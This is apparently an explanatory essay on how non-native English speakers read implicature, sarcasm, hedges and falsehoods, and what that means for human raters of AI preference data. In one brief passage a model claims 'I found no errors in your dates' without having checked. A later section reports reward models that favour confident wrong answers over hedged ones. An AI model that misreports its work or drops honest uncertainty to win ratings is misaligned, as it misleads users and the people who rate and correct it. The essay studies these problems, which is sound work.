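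If raters resemble Kavetska's participants, a team of only native speakers would not reliably notice the criticism in "The chapter titles are very well chosen." About half the team might take the reply as praise or as a mixed review. A non-native speaker who has worked in publishing could easily do better than a native speaker who hasn't. *Conversational implicature in a second language* (Bouton, 1994) found that students who had not been taught about implicature got better at understanding it rather slowly. In later comparisons described by Indiana University, people who had lived in the United States for 33 months scored 18.8 on average, only slightly higher than the 18.1 of those who had lived there for 17 months.

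### "Some" but not all

Second-language speakers often draw one kind of implicature at least as readily as native speakers. If a model says that some of a novel's chapters work well, most people infer that not all of them do. The sentence would still be true if every chapter worked well, but a reader expects a cooperative speaker to say "all" when "all" is true. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" are points on a scale of strength.

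To test whether people take "some" to mean "not all", researchers ask them whether they agree with sentences such as "Some elephants have trunks". Anyone who disagrees has apparently made that inference. *Pragmatic competence and pragmatic tolerance in foreign language acquisition* (Schulz and Wonnacott, 2024) reviews the earlier results, which conflict. Slabakova (2010) found that Korean learners of English rejected such sentences more often than native speakers did. Slabakova suggested that people make the inference easily but need mental effort to cancel it, and that they have less effort to spare in a second language. But Mazzaggio, Panizza and Surian (2021) found that Italians rejected fewer of these sentences in a foreign language than in their own, though the participants had to judge spoken sentences within three seconds.

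Schulz and Wonnacott then ran their own test with English native speakers and German learners at B2 or above. Participants imagined watching a cooking show with a foreign friend who comments on it and sometimes makes mistakes in English. They saw cartoons in which a chef moved none, some or all of nine objects, and had seven seconds to judge each comment. In the crucial cases, the chef moved all nine apples and the friend said that the chef had put some of the apples on the plate. One set of participants (55 native speakers and 54 Germans) could only agree or disagree, while another (74 native speakers and 80 Germans) judged the comments on a five-point scale.

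Both nationalities mostly disagreed with the comment, and the differences between them were not significant. Because a non-significant result can come from having too little data, Schulz and Wonnacott also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When participants had only two options, the data were about ten times more likely if there was no difference than if the Germans rejected more of the sentences, but it remained possible that the Germans rejected fewer. On the five-point scale, the data favoured no difference over a difference in either direction. They excluded 16 native speakers and 13 Germans from the five-point version for failing simple control questions, so carelessness was at least as common among native speakers.

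*Asymmetries Between Direct and Indirect Scalar Implicatures in Second Language Acquisition* (Feng and Cho, 2019) compared 26 native speakers with 24 Chinese learners of English. The learners inferred "not always" from "sometimes" more often than they inferred "sometimes" from "not always", while native speakers showed no such imbalance. A model's feedback to the novelist might include the sentence, "Your dialogue doesn't always sound natural." This implies that the dialogue sometimes does, and most people would take some comfort from that. A learner who misses this implication could take the sentence as harsher criticism than it is.

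Politeness affects the inference too. Schulz and Wonnacott describe work by Feeney and Bonnefon in which people were less likely to infer "not all" when the statement could embarrass someone. If a friend tells you that some people disliked your speech, you may well suspect that everyone did. Feedback on a novel can also embarrass its writer, so two raters could understand "some readers will find this slow" differently because one expects more tact than the other.

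### True statements that mislead

Missing an implicature has a different effect when the implicature is false. Suppose a model says "I found no errors in your dates" without having checked any. A rater who doesn't infer that the model checked isn't misled, but also has no reason to mark the answer down, so the answer isn't penalized in the preference data.

Better English could even make matters worse. A rater who draws the inference but has no reason to doubt it may reward the answer for checking the dates, so a very proficient reader is sometimes easier to mislead than someone who stopped at the literal meaning. (Outright lies are different, because the words themselves are false.)

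The scalar experiments offer some direct evidence. When the chef has moved all the apples, "The chef put some of the apples on the plate" is true but would mislead anyone who couldn't see the plate. The Germans rejected such sentences about as readily as the native speakers, so learners at B2 or above can object to a true but misleading statement when they know the facts. However, the participants could see the facts in a picture, and raters often can't check the facts. The participants may also have been correcting the imaginary friend's choice of words rather than detecting deception, because the friend made mistakes in English.

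They may not even have worked out the false message. Schulz and Wonnacott cite experiments by Kissine and de Brabanter in which people judged sentences of this kind and then chose between two paraphrases. Even those who had rejected a sentence overwhelmingly chose the paraphrase without "not all". They had apparently noticed that "some" was an odd choice without inferring anything from it. Noticing an odd word might be enough for a rater, because it is a reason to look more closely at the answer. But "I found no errors in your dates" contains nothing odd, since an honest checker would write exactly the same sentence.

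### Sarcasm

Sarcasm breaks the maxim of quality because the speaker openly says something false. In one of Mitchelson's dialogues, a student who has repeatedly recommended a class is asked about it again and replies, "Oh, no way! It was absolutely the worst." Of the 19 native speakers, 16 understood this as a recommendation, compared with 11 of the 19 non-native speakers. Six of the other eight non-native speakers took the reply literally. A rater who made this mistake would read a model's sarcastic advice as the opposite of what was meant.

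Raters who work with text can't see facial expressions, the sarcasm cue that learners handle best. When researchers presented faces, voices and written context separately, second-language speakers matched native speakers at recognising sarcasm from faces, but were less accurate than them with tone of voice and written context. In *L2 pragmatic comprehension of aural sarcasm* (2022), 51 Korean learners were faster and more accurate when a sarcastic tone went with a bad situation than with a good one. The advanced learners were more accurate than the intermediate ones, though not necessarily faster.

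Cakebread-Andrews, Ha and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to a rater's work, in *Error Analysis of NLP Models and Non-Native Speakers of English Identifying Sarcasm*. They asked 39 non-native speakers to judge whether Reddit comments were sarcastic. The writers of the comments had labelled half of them as sarcastic. Each participant judged 30 of the 300 comments, some shown with the earlier comments in the conversation. Overall, participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

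They recognised 43% of the sarcastic comments without context and 45% with it. On sincere comments, their accuracy fell from 65% without context to 56% with it, which means that with context they called 44% of the sincere comments sarcastic, almost the same share as for the sarcastic ones. Seeing the conversation made them more likely to call a comment sarcastic, but no better at telling the two kinds apart. They were most often wrong about comments that looked like ordinary questions or statements, such as "Nah stay away from Oregon, that place is terrible", which all of its readers took as sincere. They also tended to see sarcasm in sincere comments about politics.

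These results look very poor, but the study had no native speakers to compare them with. Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues mention earlier work in which 60 native speakers often disagreed about sarcasm in tweets. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct, because writers don't always label a joke they consider obvious. Three quarters of the participants were Japanese, 60% had never heard of Reddit, and about a quarter described their English as weak or worse. In the pilot, the researchers told people to choose "not sarcastic" if they were unsure. If they kept that rule, it would partly explain why participants missed so much sarcasm. A paid rater with good English should do better, but the study doesn't show how much better.

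More proficient readers come close to native speakers on easier material. In Kavetska's test, which described each situation clearly, about three quarters of both native and non-native speakers understood the ironic remarks, and the Germans did better than the native speakers. *Task Effects in Irony Comprehension in English as a Foreign Language* (Bromberek-Dyzman, Kowalik and Pękacz, 2023) also cites earlier evidence that people may process irony as quickly and accurately in a foreign language as in their own, although other studies found them less efficient. The Reddit study's results probably differed partly because its comments came from real arguments between strangers, with references that outsiders wouldn't recognise.

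Raters should therefore have less trouble with sarcasm when the prompt openly asks for it, as with the reluctant, sarcastic chatbot in OpenAI's sample prompts. The risk is greater when the user is sarcastic. If someone writes "Wonderful, that fixed everything" after a failed repair, a rater who takes it literally will prefer the answer that says "You're welcome" over the one that apologises and tries again.

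### Emotional tone

In another of Mitchelson's dialogues, a student who organised a study session reports that the "other individual persons" who had committed to come "ultimately proved absent". When given options to choose from, 15 of 19 non-native speakers and all the native speakers understood that the student was disappointed. But when participants explained their interpretation, ten native speakers and only two non-native speakers mentioned the stiff, formal wording. Asked directly, 12 native speakers and seven non-native speakers said that the wording wasn't clear and simple.

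Stiffness of this kind matters in chatbot answers because an answer can be correct and polite but still sound cold. If non-native raters notice it less, they will penalise it less, and the reward model will learn less about it from them. Their ratings would look as if they cared less about warmth. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one sentence that Mitchelson wrote to sound unnatural. A rater's variety of English could also matter, because a phrase that sounds stiff in Georgia may be normal in Delhi.

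People's performance also depends on what they are asked to judge. Bromberek-Dyzman and colleagues gave 150 advanced Polish users of English short stories that ended in sincere or ironic praise or criticism. Of these participants, 83 judged whether statements were true or false, and the other 67 judged the emotional value of the comments. How efficiently participants understood irony differed between the two tasks. A rater who accurately judges whether an answer is true may therefore be better or worse at judging whether it is kind, so developers who want raters to assess tone should test them on that task.

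When 91 Chinese learners and 27 native speakers studying in Britain rated 35 tweets, the learners interpreted the sarcasm as harsher than the native speakers did. This is some evidence, at least for sarcasm, against the idea that insults and compliments have less force in a second language. If that were true, non-native raters would be more tolerant of rude answers and less impressed by flattery, even when they understood both perfectly. The learners also had more trouble identifying the sarcasm's target and purpose, and someone who can't tell whom a joke is aimed at may miss that it is friendly. Raters with the same tendency would mark down a teasing answer that the user had asked for and would have enjoyed.

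## Experiments on hedges and words of probability

A hedge such as "might" or "likely" shows that a claim is uncertain, but not how uncertain it is. When a model writes "Agents might find the opening slow", one rater may take this as an even chance of trouble and another as a remote one. Hedges still seem easier to understand than sarcasm, because most English courses teach these words and a reader doesn't need to know the speaker to understand them. In experiments where people turn such words into numbers, learners and native speakers agree about most of them, and the clearest exception is "might".

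### "May" and "might"

In *May vs. Might in native vs. non-native English*, Filipović (2016) tested 27 native and 30 non-native speakers of English, all master's students at a British university. Most of the non-native speakers had Chinese, Japanese or Spanish as their first language. The students acted as jurors and read six short witness statements. Four contained "may" or "might", as in "He may have dropped the keys somewhere around there." Half of each group read two of these with "may" and two with "might", and the other half read them with the verbs swapped, so differences between the events could not explain a difference between the verbs. The other two statements used "must have" and "will have". Filipović had the students read the statements rather than hear them because a fluent speaker can seem more trustworthy.

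After each statement, the students rated how certain the witness was and how possible it was that events had happened as described, both from 0 to 7. They also estimated the chance that the witness was right.

| Average rating | Native, "may" | Native, "might" | Non-native, "may" | Non-native, "might" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of the event (0–7) | 2.63 | 2.63 | 3.03 | 1.66 |
| Certainty of the witness (0–7) | 2.66 | 2.53 | 2.93 | 1.40 |
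| Chance that the witness was right | 50% | 46% | 47% | 27% |

The two groups did not differ significantly on "may", but the non-native speakers rated "might" significantly lower on both scales. Both groups rated "must" and "will" above "may" and "might", without a significant difference between the groups. The non-native speakers therefore knew in general how English verbs express certainty, so weak English probably does not explain why they rated "might" lower.

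Filipović argues that the non-native participants had learned a rule that most native speakers don't follow. The main reference grammars of English treat "may" and "might" as largely interchangeable when they express possibility, and add only that "might" is more tentative for some speakers. Textbooks for learners emphasize the difference more. One that the participants had used states that "might is more tentative than may", and another that "might" sometimes suggests a smaller possibility. In a questionnaire after the experiment, all the non-native participants confirmed that they had found it convenient to remember the two verbs as having different meanings. Filipović also argues that most languages have no close equivalents of these verbs, so learners would have little to carry over from their own.

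The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Filipović did not compare students who had used different textbooks, and people may not remember accurately how they learned a word. The non-native speakers had all taken an English test to enter the university, but Filipović does not report results by score, so it is unclear whether very advanced learners lose the distinction. The ratings didn't vary by first language, but the study had at most nine speakers of any one language, so it was unlikely to detect such variation.

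The design may also have exaggerated the effect. Every student saw both verbs, in texts of a few sentences where little else indicated how sure the witness was. In 98% of cases, students gave the same ratings to both statements they read with the same verb, although the events were as different as a man being hit by a bottle and someone dropping keys. They seem to have been rating the verb more than the event. A rater reading a page of advice about a novel is unlikely to give one verb that much attention.

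A much larger survey supports the result for native speakers. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski (2026) published the answers of more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz and assigned a percentage to each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated averages of 41.9% for "may happen" and 40.0% for "might happen", with a median of 40% for both. At least three quarters of the participants spoke English as their first language.

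Answers varied far more between individuals than between the two phrases. The middle 80% of answers for "might happen" ranged from 15% to 60%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) of about 18 points. Filipović's average native speaker and average learner differed by 19 points on "might", and two native speakers can easily differ by that much. But native speakers' answers fall both above and below their average, so a large team of them would average near 40%, while a team of learners like Filipović's would average well below that.

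The quiz data could also be used to test the result for learners, because 760 participants said English was not their first language, and all but 40 of them described themselves as fluent. Nobody seems to have published this group's figures for "may" and "might" separately. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes an analysis that included English background, but mentions only small effects of age, education and country. The analysis estimated one effect per background across all 19 phrases, so a gap on "might" alone would barely have shown up.

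### Other words of probability

In *Bilingual Decision Making*, Brooks (2015) asked 34 native English speakers and 146 intermediate and advanced learners to put numbers on ten expressions, from "rare" to "very probable", in four tasks. The native speakers were at the University of Arizona, nearly all of them undergraduates, and the learners were at its language institute.

In the first task, participants gave each expression, shown on its own, a number from 0 to 100. The averages for native speakers and learners differed by no more than about six points on any expression. "Likely" averaged 69 for native speakers and 64 for learners, "possible" 52 and 57, and "unlikely" 14 and 21. Brooks saw no distinct pattern. However, the learners' average was closer to 50 for nine of the ten expressions, as would be expected if a few more learners had misread a word or guessed. Their answers for the three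 lowest expressions also varied more than the native speakers' did. That looks more like rater noise than a shared difference in meaning.

In the second task, participants imagined a friend describing the chance of drawing a white ball from a tray, and gave the lowest and highest number the friend would have in mind. Native speakers gave wider ranges than learners did for nine of the ten expressions, though the differences were mostly small. For "possible", the native speakers' range covered 24 points on average and the learners' 20. If this holds more widely, learners treat these words as slightly more precise than native speakers do, which would fit the habit of giving each word its own meaning.

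The last two tasks put the expressions into sentences. In one, participants read, for instance, that it was "likely" for Sandra to go jogging, and estimated how many times a month she went. In the other, they estimated how many times a day Sam logged in to Facebook. In Brooks's tables, learners' estimates were higher on average than native speakers' for all ten expressions in both tasks. For "possible", their estimates averaged 30 jogs a month and 31 logins a day, compared with 23 and 22 for native speakers.

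These figures are hard to trust. Native speakers' average for "usually" was 39 jogging trips a month, and Spanish speakers' average for "very probable" was 51. Few people jog that often, so some participants in both groups probably wrote a percentage instead of a number of trips. If learners made this mistake more often, their averages would be higher even if they understood the expressions perfectly. Brooks's discussion also contradicts the tables by putting the native speakers higher in both tasks. The statistical tests fit a sample of about 25 people, not 180. They showed no significant overall difference between the groups in the first three tasks, and the borderline result in the fourth doesn't match the test statistic printed beside it. The study therefore doesn't establish that learners read these words as higher or lower than native speakers do.

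The jogging task results suggest that an average for all learners can hide large differences between speakers of different first languages. Speakers of Spanish and Portuguese gave higher averages than native speakers for all ten expressions, while Arabic speakers gave lower ones for the six strongest. For "unlikely", the Chinese speakers' average was 26 trips a month and the Arabic speakers' was 8, although there were only 11 Chinese speakers. Even if some of these differences come from confusion about the question, two teams of non-native raters could differ from each other more than either differs from a team of native speakers.

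Non-native speakers may interpret English words of probability differently partly because they give them the values of equivalent words in their own language. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, asked 229 Polish speakers with good English to put a percentage on 29 expressions in both languages. The ratings differed significantly for 13 expressions, but in both directions and by only about two points on average. Polish speakers therefore seem to give an English expression much the same value as its Polish translation. This would make their ratings differ from those of native English speakers only if native speakers of the two languages give equivalent expressions different values. Milczarski and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such differences between English speakers and speakers of Dutch, French, German and Chinese.

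Professional training doesn't remove such differences, even among accountants, whose job includes deciding what "probable" means in a financial report. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* compared American accountants with German-speaking ones, using terms from international accounting standards. Some of the German speakers read the terms in German and others in English. All three groups differed significantly, and the researchers attributed more of the differences to language and culture than to translation.

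### How a hedge could affect a rating

Suppose a model gives the novelist two answers that differ in one word: "Agents may find the opening slow" and "Agents might find the opening slow." Most native speakers would have no reason to prefer either. A rater who reads "might" as Filipović's non-native participants did would take the second answer as a much weaker warning than "might" usually conveys in the model's training data, which comes largely from people who use the two verbs interchangeably.

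This harms the second answer if the rater thinks the opening is slow, because the weaker warning then looks too timid. It helps if the rater thinks the opening is fine, because the weaker warning then looks less wrong. The same applies to facts. A rater who reads "might" as 27% will give a correct but hedged answer less credit than one who reads it as 46%, and will more readily forgive a false one. The preference data would not show that the raters read the word differently.

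The effect on real ratings is probably smaller than Filipović's figures suggest, because answers usually contain several hedges and often give reasons that also indicate the model's confidence level. Raters who can check a fact may also care more about whether it is right than how it is phrased. The effect should be strongest for advice and predictions, where raters can't look up the answer.

People disagree about hedges in AI answers even when they share a background. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that a model seemed to give its own answer. It excluded people whose lowest figure for a very confident phrase was under 40%, or whose highest figure for a very doubtful one was over 60%. Nobody failed this check in English, German, French or Italian, but three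 of the ten failed in Hindi, two in Chinese and one in Japanese. Even among those who passed, some people's ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. The check removes careless workers, but it could also remove careful ones who read a hedge unusually.

Raters agree more easily on broad categories. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators rated the certainty of expressions from 1 to 7, and the researchers grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. Individual annotators matched the agreed category 79% to 93% of the time. But the researchers had picked people whose ratings were close to their own, so an ordinary team would probably agree less.

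### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

A hedge can also lower an answer's rating when everyone understands it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports several tests of this from 2023. In one, researchers counted expressions of doubt, such as "I think" or "perhaps", and of certainty, such as "I'm sure", in four public preference datasets. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. In direct comparisons, raters preferred doubtful answers 9% less often than plain ones. Plain answers also did slightly better than those with words like "certainly", so the raters seemed to dislike doubt rather than favour emphatic certainty.

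In another test, the researchers used a reward model trained on these datasets to score the beginnings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The gap between plain and doubtful answers was far larger than the small difference in the preference data would suggest.

The preference data does not prove that raters penalised the hedges themselves. Models may hedge more when they are wrong, so raters may have been right to reject many of the hedged answers. When the same researchers had language models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were correct, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. The instructions given to raters also matter. OpenAI suspected that its instructions had made InstructGPT too cautious.

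The researchers also tested how hedges affect readers. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capitals with only the beginning of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on both emphatic and plain replies about 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply began with a hedge. Readers evidently take an answer without hedges as confident, so a model that learns to drop its hedges will sound surer even without adding words like "certainly".

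Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one from the 2023 tests and the model that led a standard ranking. To separate hedging from accuracy, they compared the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy at picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%.

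This shows that the reward models are biased but not where the bias came from, because Fein and colleagues did not examine the people or systems that had produced the training data, which outsiders can seldom do. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, notes that little is known about who annotated most reward datasets. The dislike of doubt is therefore a finding about raters in general, and no published comparison appears to show whether, or how strongly, non-native raters share it. They could penalise "might" more heavily because it sounds weaker to them, or less heavily if they come from cultures that expect an adviser to be modest.

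Developers can reduce the bias without knowing its source. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. The corrected models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but scored hedged answers higher where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Because the correction targets the difference between hedged and direct answers, it would not necessarily help a reward model that had learned from its raters to score "might" below "may".

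## Experiments on telling lies from truth

False answers often contain no hedge, so raters have to decide for themselves whether to believe them. Psychologists have studied a similar decision for decades by showing people true and false statements and asking which are lies. Most people are bad at this, and in the main experiment on whether English proficiency matters, observers with weaker English did no worse than the rest. Language may matter more for written falsehoods. In two experiments, people were worse at telling false headlines from true ones in a foreign language, but in two others, language made no difference to how credible fake news seemed.

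### Sensitivity and bias

An observer may catch many lies by being good at telling them from the truth, or just by calling most statements lies. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing uncertain decisions, separates these two possibilities. It uses the share of lies that the observer calls lies (hits) and the share of true statements that the observer wrongly calls lies (false alarms):

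sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

bias: c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the observer leans towards believing people (a truth bias), and a negative c means a lean towards disbelieving them (a lie bias).

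| Observer (illustrative) | d′ | c | Lies caught | Honest people accused | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| More trusting | 0.51 | 0.3 | 48% | 29% | 60% |
| Less sensitive | 0.25 | 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |

The last column assumes that half the statements are lies. The trusting observer catches fewer lies than the neutral one but also accuses fewer honest people, and gets about as many answers right. The less sensitive observer catches fewer lies than the neutral one and accuses more honest people. The trusting observer would look like the worst of the three if they were judged only on lies caught.

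### Observers with different levels of English

In *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non‐native Speakers' Deception*, Leach, Snellings and Gazaille (2017) tested how observers' own English affects their judgments of whether someone is lying. In the study, 284 native and non-native English speakers watched videos of people who said they had not cheated on a test, some of whom were lying. Observers with weaker English could tell lies from truth as well as the others, but observers with better English believed the speakers more often.

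An Ontario Tech University thesis, *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, appears to describe the same experiment, with 284 observers and similar videos. It also found no effect on observers' ability to tell lies from truth, but it found the opposite bias, with less proficient observers more likely to judge speakers truthful. Peer review is a reason to prefer the published version, but the difference could come from a changed analysis or an error in either summary. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether raters with weaker English would be more trusting or more suspicious.

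People detect lies so poorly that weaker English has little room to make them worse, which makes the result on which the two versions agree less reassuring. *The Ability to Detect False Statements as a Function of the Type* (Evans, Pimentel and colleagues, 2017) puts average human accuracy at 54%. For an unbiased observer who judges equal numbers of lies and truths, that corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2. A task that native speakers could do well would be a better test of whether proficiency matters.

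Other research also suggests that people differ more in bias than in sensitivity. A 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, cited in *Investigating deception in second language speakers* (Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues, 2018), found that people vary little in how accurately they detect lies but do vary in how readily they believe others. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* tested people on speakers of their own language and of a foreign one, and found no individual differences in how well they detected deception. Experience with non-native speakers may not matter much either. Evans and Michael got consistent results from two groups of observers with very different amounts of such experience, according to the FIU News article *Non-native English speakers may be judged unfairly in interrogations* (2014).

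### How observers judge non-native speakers

Most research on lies and second languages varies the speaker's English, not the observer's. In *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers* (Da Silva and Leach, 2013), 51 students judged 30 video clips and tended to believe native speakers and disbelieve second-language speakers. Wylie, Pena, Miller and colleagues (2022) reviewed 11 studies in *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non‐native speakers versus native speakers* and found the same pattern in most of them.

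Studies disagree about whether non-native speakers' lies are harder to detect. In *The effect of target language proficiency on deception detection among undergraduate students*, Solodukhin had 132 observers judge 56 speakers at four levels of English. The observers did worst with beginners. Evans and colleagues also compared four levels, but their observers did best with the least proficient speakers, mainly because they caught more of those speakers' lies. Lying in a language you speak badly takes more effort, and the effort may show. But honest people who speak a language badly also pause, look nervous and leave out details, so observers can easily mistake poor English for lying.

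These studies concern discrimination against non-native speakers, so they are not evidence about non-native raters. A language model has no accent and usually writes fluent English. But one idea from this research may still apply to raters. People find a message more believable when it is easy to take in, and Akehurst and colleagues suggest that this is one reason listeners distrust foreign accents. A rater with weaker English has to work harder to read the same answer, so they might believe it less. That would fit the published version of the 284-observer study better than the thesis.

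### From videos to written answers

Someone who lies on camera about cheating knows the truth, and the strain of hiding it may show in their voice or face. A model's false answer is usually as fluent as its true ones. Observers in these experiments also cannot independently check whether a student cheated, while a rater can often use knowledge of the subject or look up a claim. Checking statements against known facts helps a good deal. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* cites research in which analysing the content of statements raised accuracy to 71%. Knowledge of the subject may therefore matter more for a rater than a general talent for spotting liars.

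Results can also change with the medium. Akehurst and colleagues interviewed 52 people in English at a mock border control, where some lied about their identity. Another 128 people then judged the interviews from video with sound, silent video, sound alone or a transcript. When the interviewee was a non-native speaker, the judges told lies from truth better with a transcript or silent video than when they could hear the accent. Even the transcripts, though, were of people answering questions about themselves, which is quite different from a chatbot explaining a tax rule.

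The experiments also use outright lies, so they don't cover true but misleading statements such as "I found no errors in your dates."

### False news in a second language

Experiments on news are closer to what raters do, because participants judge written claims about the world. *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (Muda, Pennycook and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with a total of 570 proficient bilinguals. Each participant judged headlines in both their native language and a foreign one, so differences between participants in personality, education or culture could not explain the result.

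In both experiments, participants found false headlines more believable in the foreign language. They found true headlines less believable in the foreign language in the first experiment, which used international news, and equally believable in both languages in the second, which used more local news. If the foreign language had made people more trusting, they would have believed true headlines more as well. Muda and colleagues used signal detection theory to confirm that participants had become worse at telling true headlines from false ones and had not changed their strategy for answering. They would resemble the less sensitive observer in the table above.

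The participants were proficient, so hiring only fluent raters might not avoid the problem. However, readers mostly judge a one-line headline by whether it sounds plausible, while a model's answer is longer and may contain contradictions or weak arguments that reveal that a claim is false. The extra text could help second-language readers who read carefully, but it could also tire those who read slowly.

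*Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* reports a conflicting result. In two experiments, university students read fake news stories in their native language or a foreign one. The researchers expected students to be more analytical, and so less credulous, in the foreign language, but Bayesian analyses of both experiments supported no difference. In the second experiment, credibility was strongly related to how much negative emotion a story aroused, in either language. The two papers disagree about whether a foreign language makes false news more believable, but neither found that it makes readers harder to fool.

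Even people who know two languages equally well may trust them differently. In *How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation*, Erlich, Aslett and colleagues (2025) gave 1,897 Ukrainians recent news articles in either Ukrainian or Russian, with the language chosen at random. Nearly everyone in Ukraine reports high proficiency in both. The researchers had expected people to be more sceptical in their less preferred language, but both groups rated false or misleading articles as more accurate in Ukrainian than in Russian. On a four-point scale, the difference was 0.18 points among people who preferred Ukrainian and 0.15 among those who preferred Russian. The result suggests that a language's associations can affect belief separately from how well people read it, although few people have as strong a reason to distrust a language as Ukrainians had in 2024.

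Some readers may see English as more authoritative than their first language. *Use of a language intervention to reduce vaccine hesitancy* found that Chinese speakers trusted the same information about COVID-19 vaccines more in English than in Chinese. If people simply believed whatever was easiest to read, they would have trusted the Chinese version more. If raters extend the same trust to false medical advice in English, they will miss more of it. But the study didn't use false information, and people may trust English more on medicine than on other subjects.

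Dankova is one of the few researchers who have compared how native and second-language readers judge text written by a language model. In *You Had Better Check the Facts*, 88 native speakers and 40 advanced second-language speakers read medical news excerpts and guessed whether a person or GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written each one. The native speakers identified 79% of the machine-written texts and 80% of the human ones. The second-language speakers did almost as well on the machine-written texts (77%) but identified only 71% of the human ones.

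Dankova concluded that second-language readers were as good as native speakers at spotting machine writing but more sceptical, perhaps because they feared looking naive. The percentages could also be read differently. If correctly identifying a machine-written text counts as a hit, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.64 for native speakers and 1.28 for second-language readers, while bias (c) is similar, at 0.01 and −0.09. Most of the difference therefore looks like lower sensitivity, with at most a slight lean towards suspicion. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers and each reader judged only six texts.

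The task was also to recognise machine-written text rather than falsehoods, and GPT-2 made crude mistakes that current models rarely make. But one finding probably carries over. Factual errors and internal contradictions were the best clues for native speakers, well ahead of grammar and formatting, and the second-language readers' answers suggested the same.

### Scam emails

Phishing emails use false statements to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In *Why They Ignore English Emails*, Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that non-native speakers were more likely to fall for them. Their own survey of 862 people in Germany, South Korea and Japan found that those who lacked confidence in English were more inclined to ignore English emails.

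Ignoring emails can protect people who can't tell which ones are false. For *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 19 African refugees in the United States and to African and US-born students. The refugees, many of whom had limited English and little experience with computers, did not interact with the emails, while some students in both groups gave away data. Raters have to judge every answer, so they can't ignore an English answer that puzzles them and may have to guess whether it is honest.

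In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues showed phishing, ambiguous and legitimate emails to 400 fluent English speakers in the United States, 100 native speakers each of Mandarin, Korean, Spanish and English. The second-language speakers were less likely to fall for phishing than the native English speakers. They may have been better at detecting it, or they may have distrusted emails in general. A rater with such general distrust would also reject honest answers.

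A familiar language can make a scam more persuasive. For *Language as Lure*, Spero, Seow and colleagues sent 2,000 government employees in a Melanesian country a simulated phishing email each month for four months. The emails were in English or the local language, and all the employees were competent in both. Requests for help in the local language worked best, as PMN News reported in *Church-linked phishing emails in Pacific languages have high success rates*. By the same logic, a manipulative appeal in English might move a non-native rater less than a native one. But a request that seems to come from your own church has a social force that a chatbot's answer lacks.

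### Yes-or-no labels and comparisons

The effect of a bias towards belief depends on what the developer asks raters to do. Suppose raters label 1,000 answers as deceptive or honest, and 100 of them are deceptive. With the illustrative figures above, neutral raters catch 60 of the deceptive answers and wrongly flag 360 honest ones, so they label 420 answers as deceptive. More trusting raters catch 48 and wrongly flag about 260, so they label about 310 as deceptive. The measured rate of deception falls from 42% to about 31%, although the answers are the same and both groups are equally good at telling deceptive answers from honest ones. If each group had labelled a different model, and both models were equally deceptive, the one labelled by the more trusting raters would have looked more honest.

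Comparisons can remove this bias the same way they remove severity. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a rater shown one honest and one deceptive answer picks the honest one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. This probability doesn't depend on c, so the neutral and trusting raters would both pick the honest answer 64% of the time. The less sensitive rater would pick it 57% of the time.

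If Muda and colleagues are right that people are less able to tell lies from truth in a foreign language, asking raters to compare answers instead of labelling each one would not solve that problem. Comparison also doesn't remove the effect of a rater's trust when the rater trusts some answers more than others. A rater who finds medical English especially authoritative may believe a confident falsehood full of technical terms over a plain and correct reply, and the reward model would then learn to favour the falsehood.

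## How native and non-native English teachers score learners' language

Language testers have compared native and non-native raters since at least the 1980s, because a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on who gives it. The raters are mostly English teachers scoring learners' speech or writing. Native and non-native teachers usually give similar scores overall, but partly for different reasons. Those reasons matter more than the scores for preference data, because a rater's general severity applies equally to both answers being compared, but the weight the rater gives each criterion can still affect which answer they prefer.

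### Overall scores

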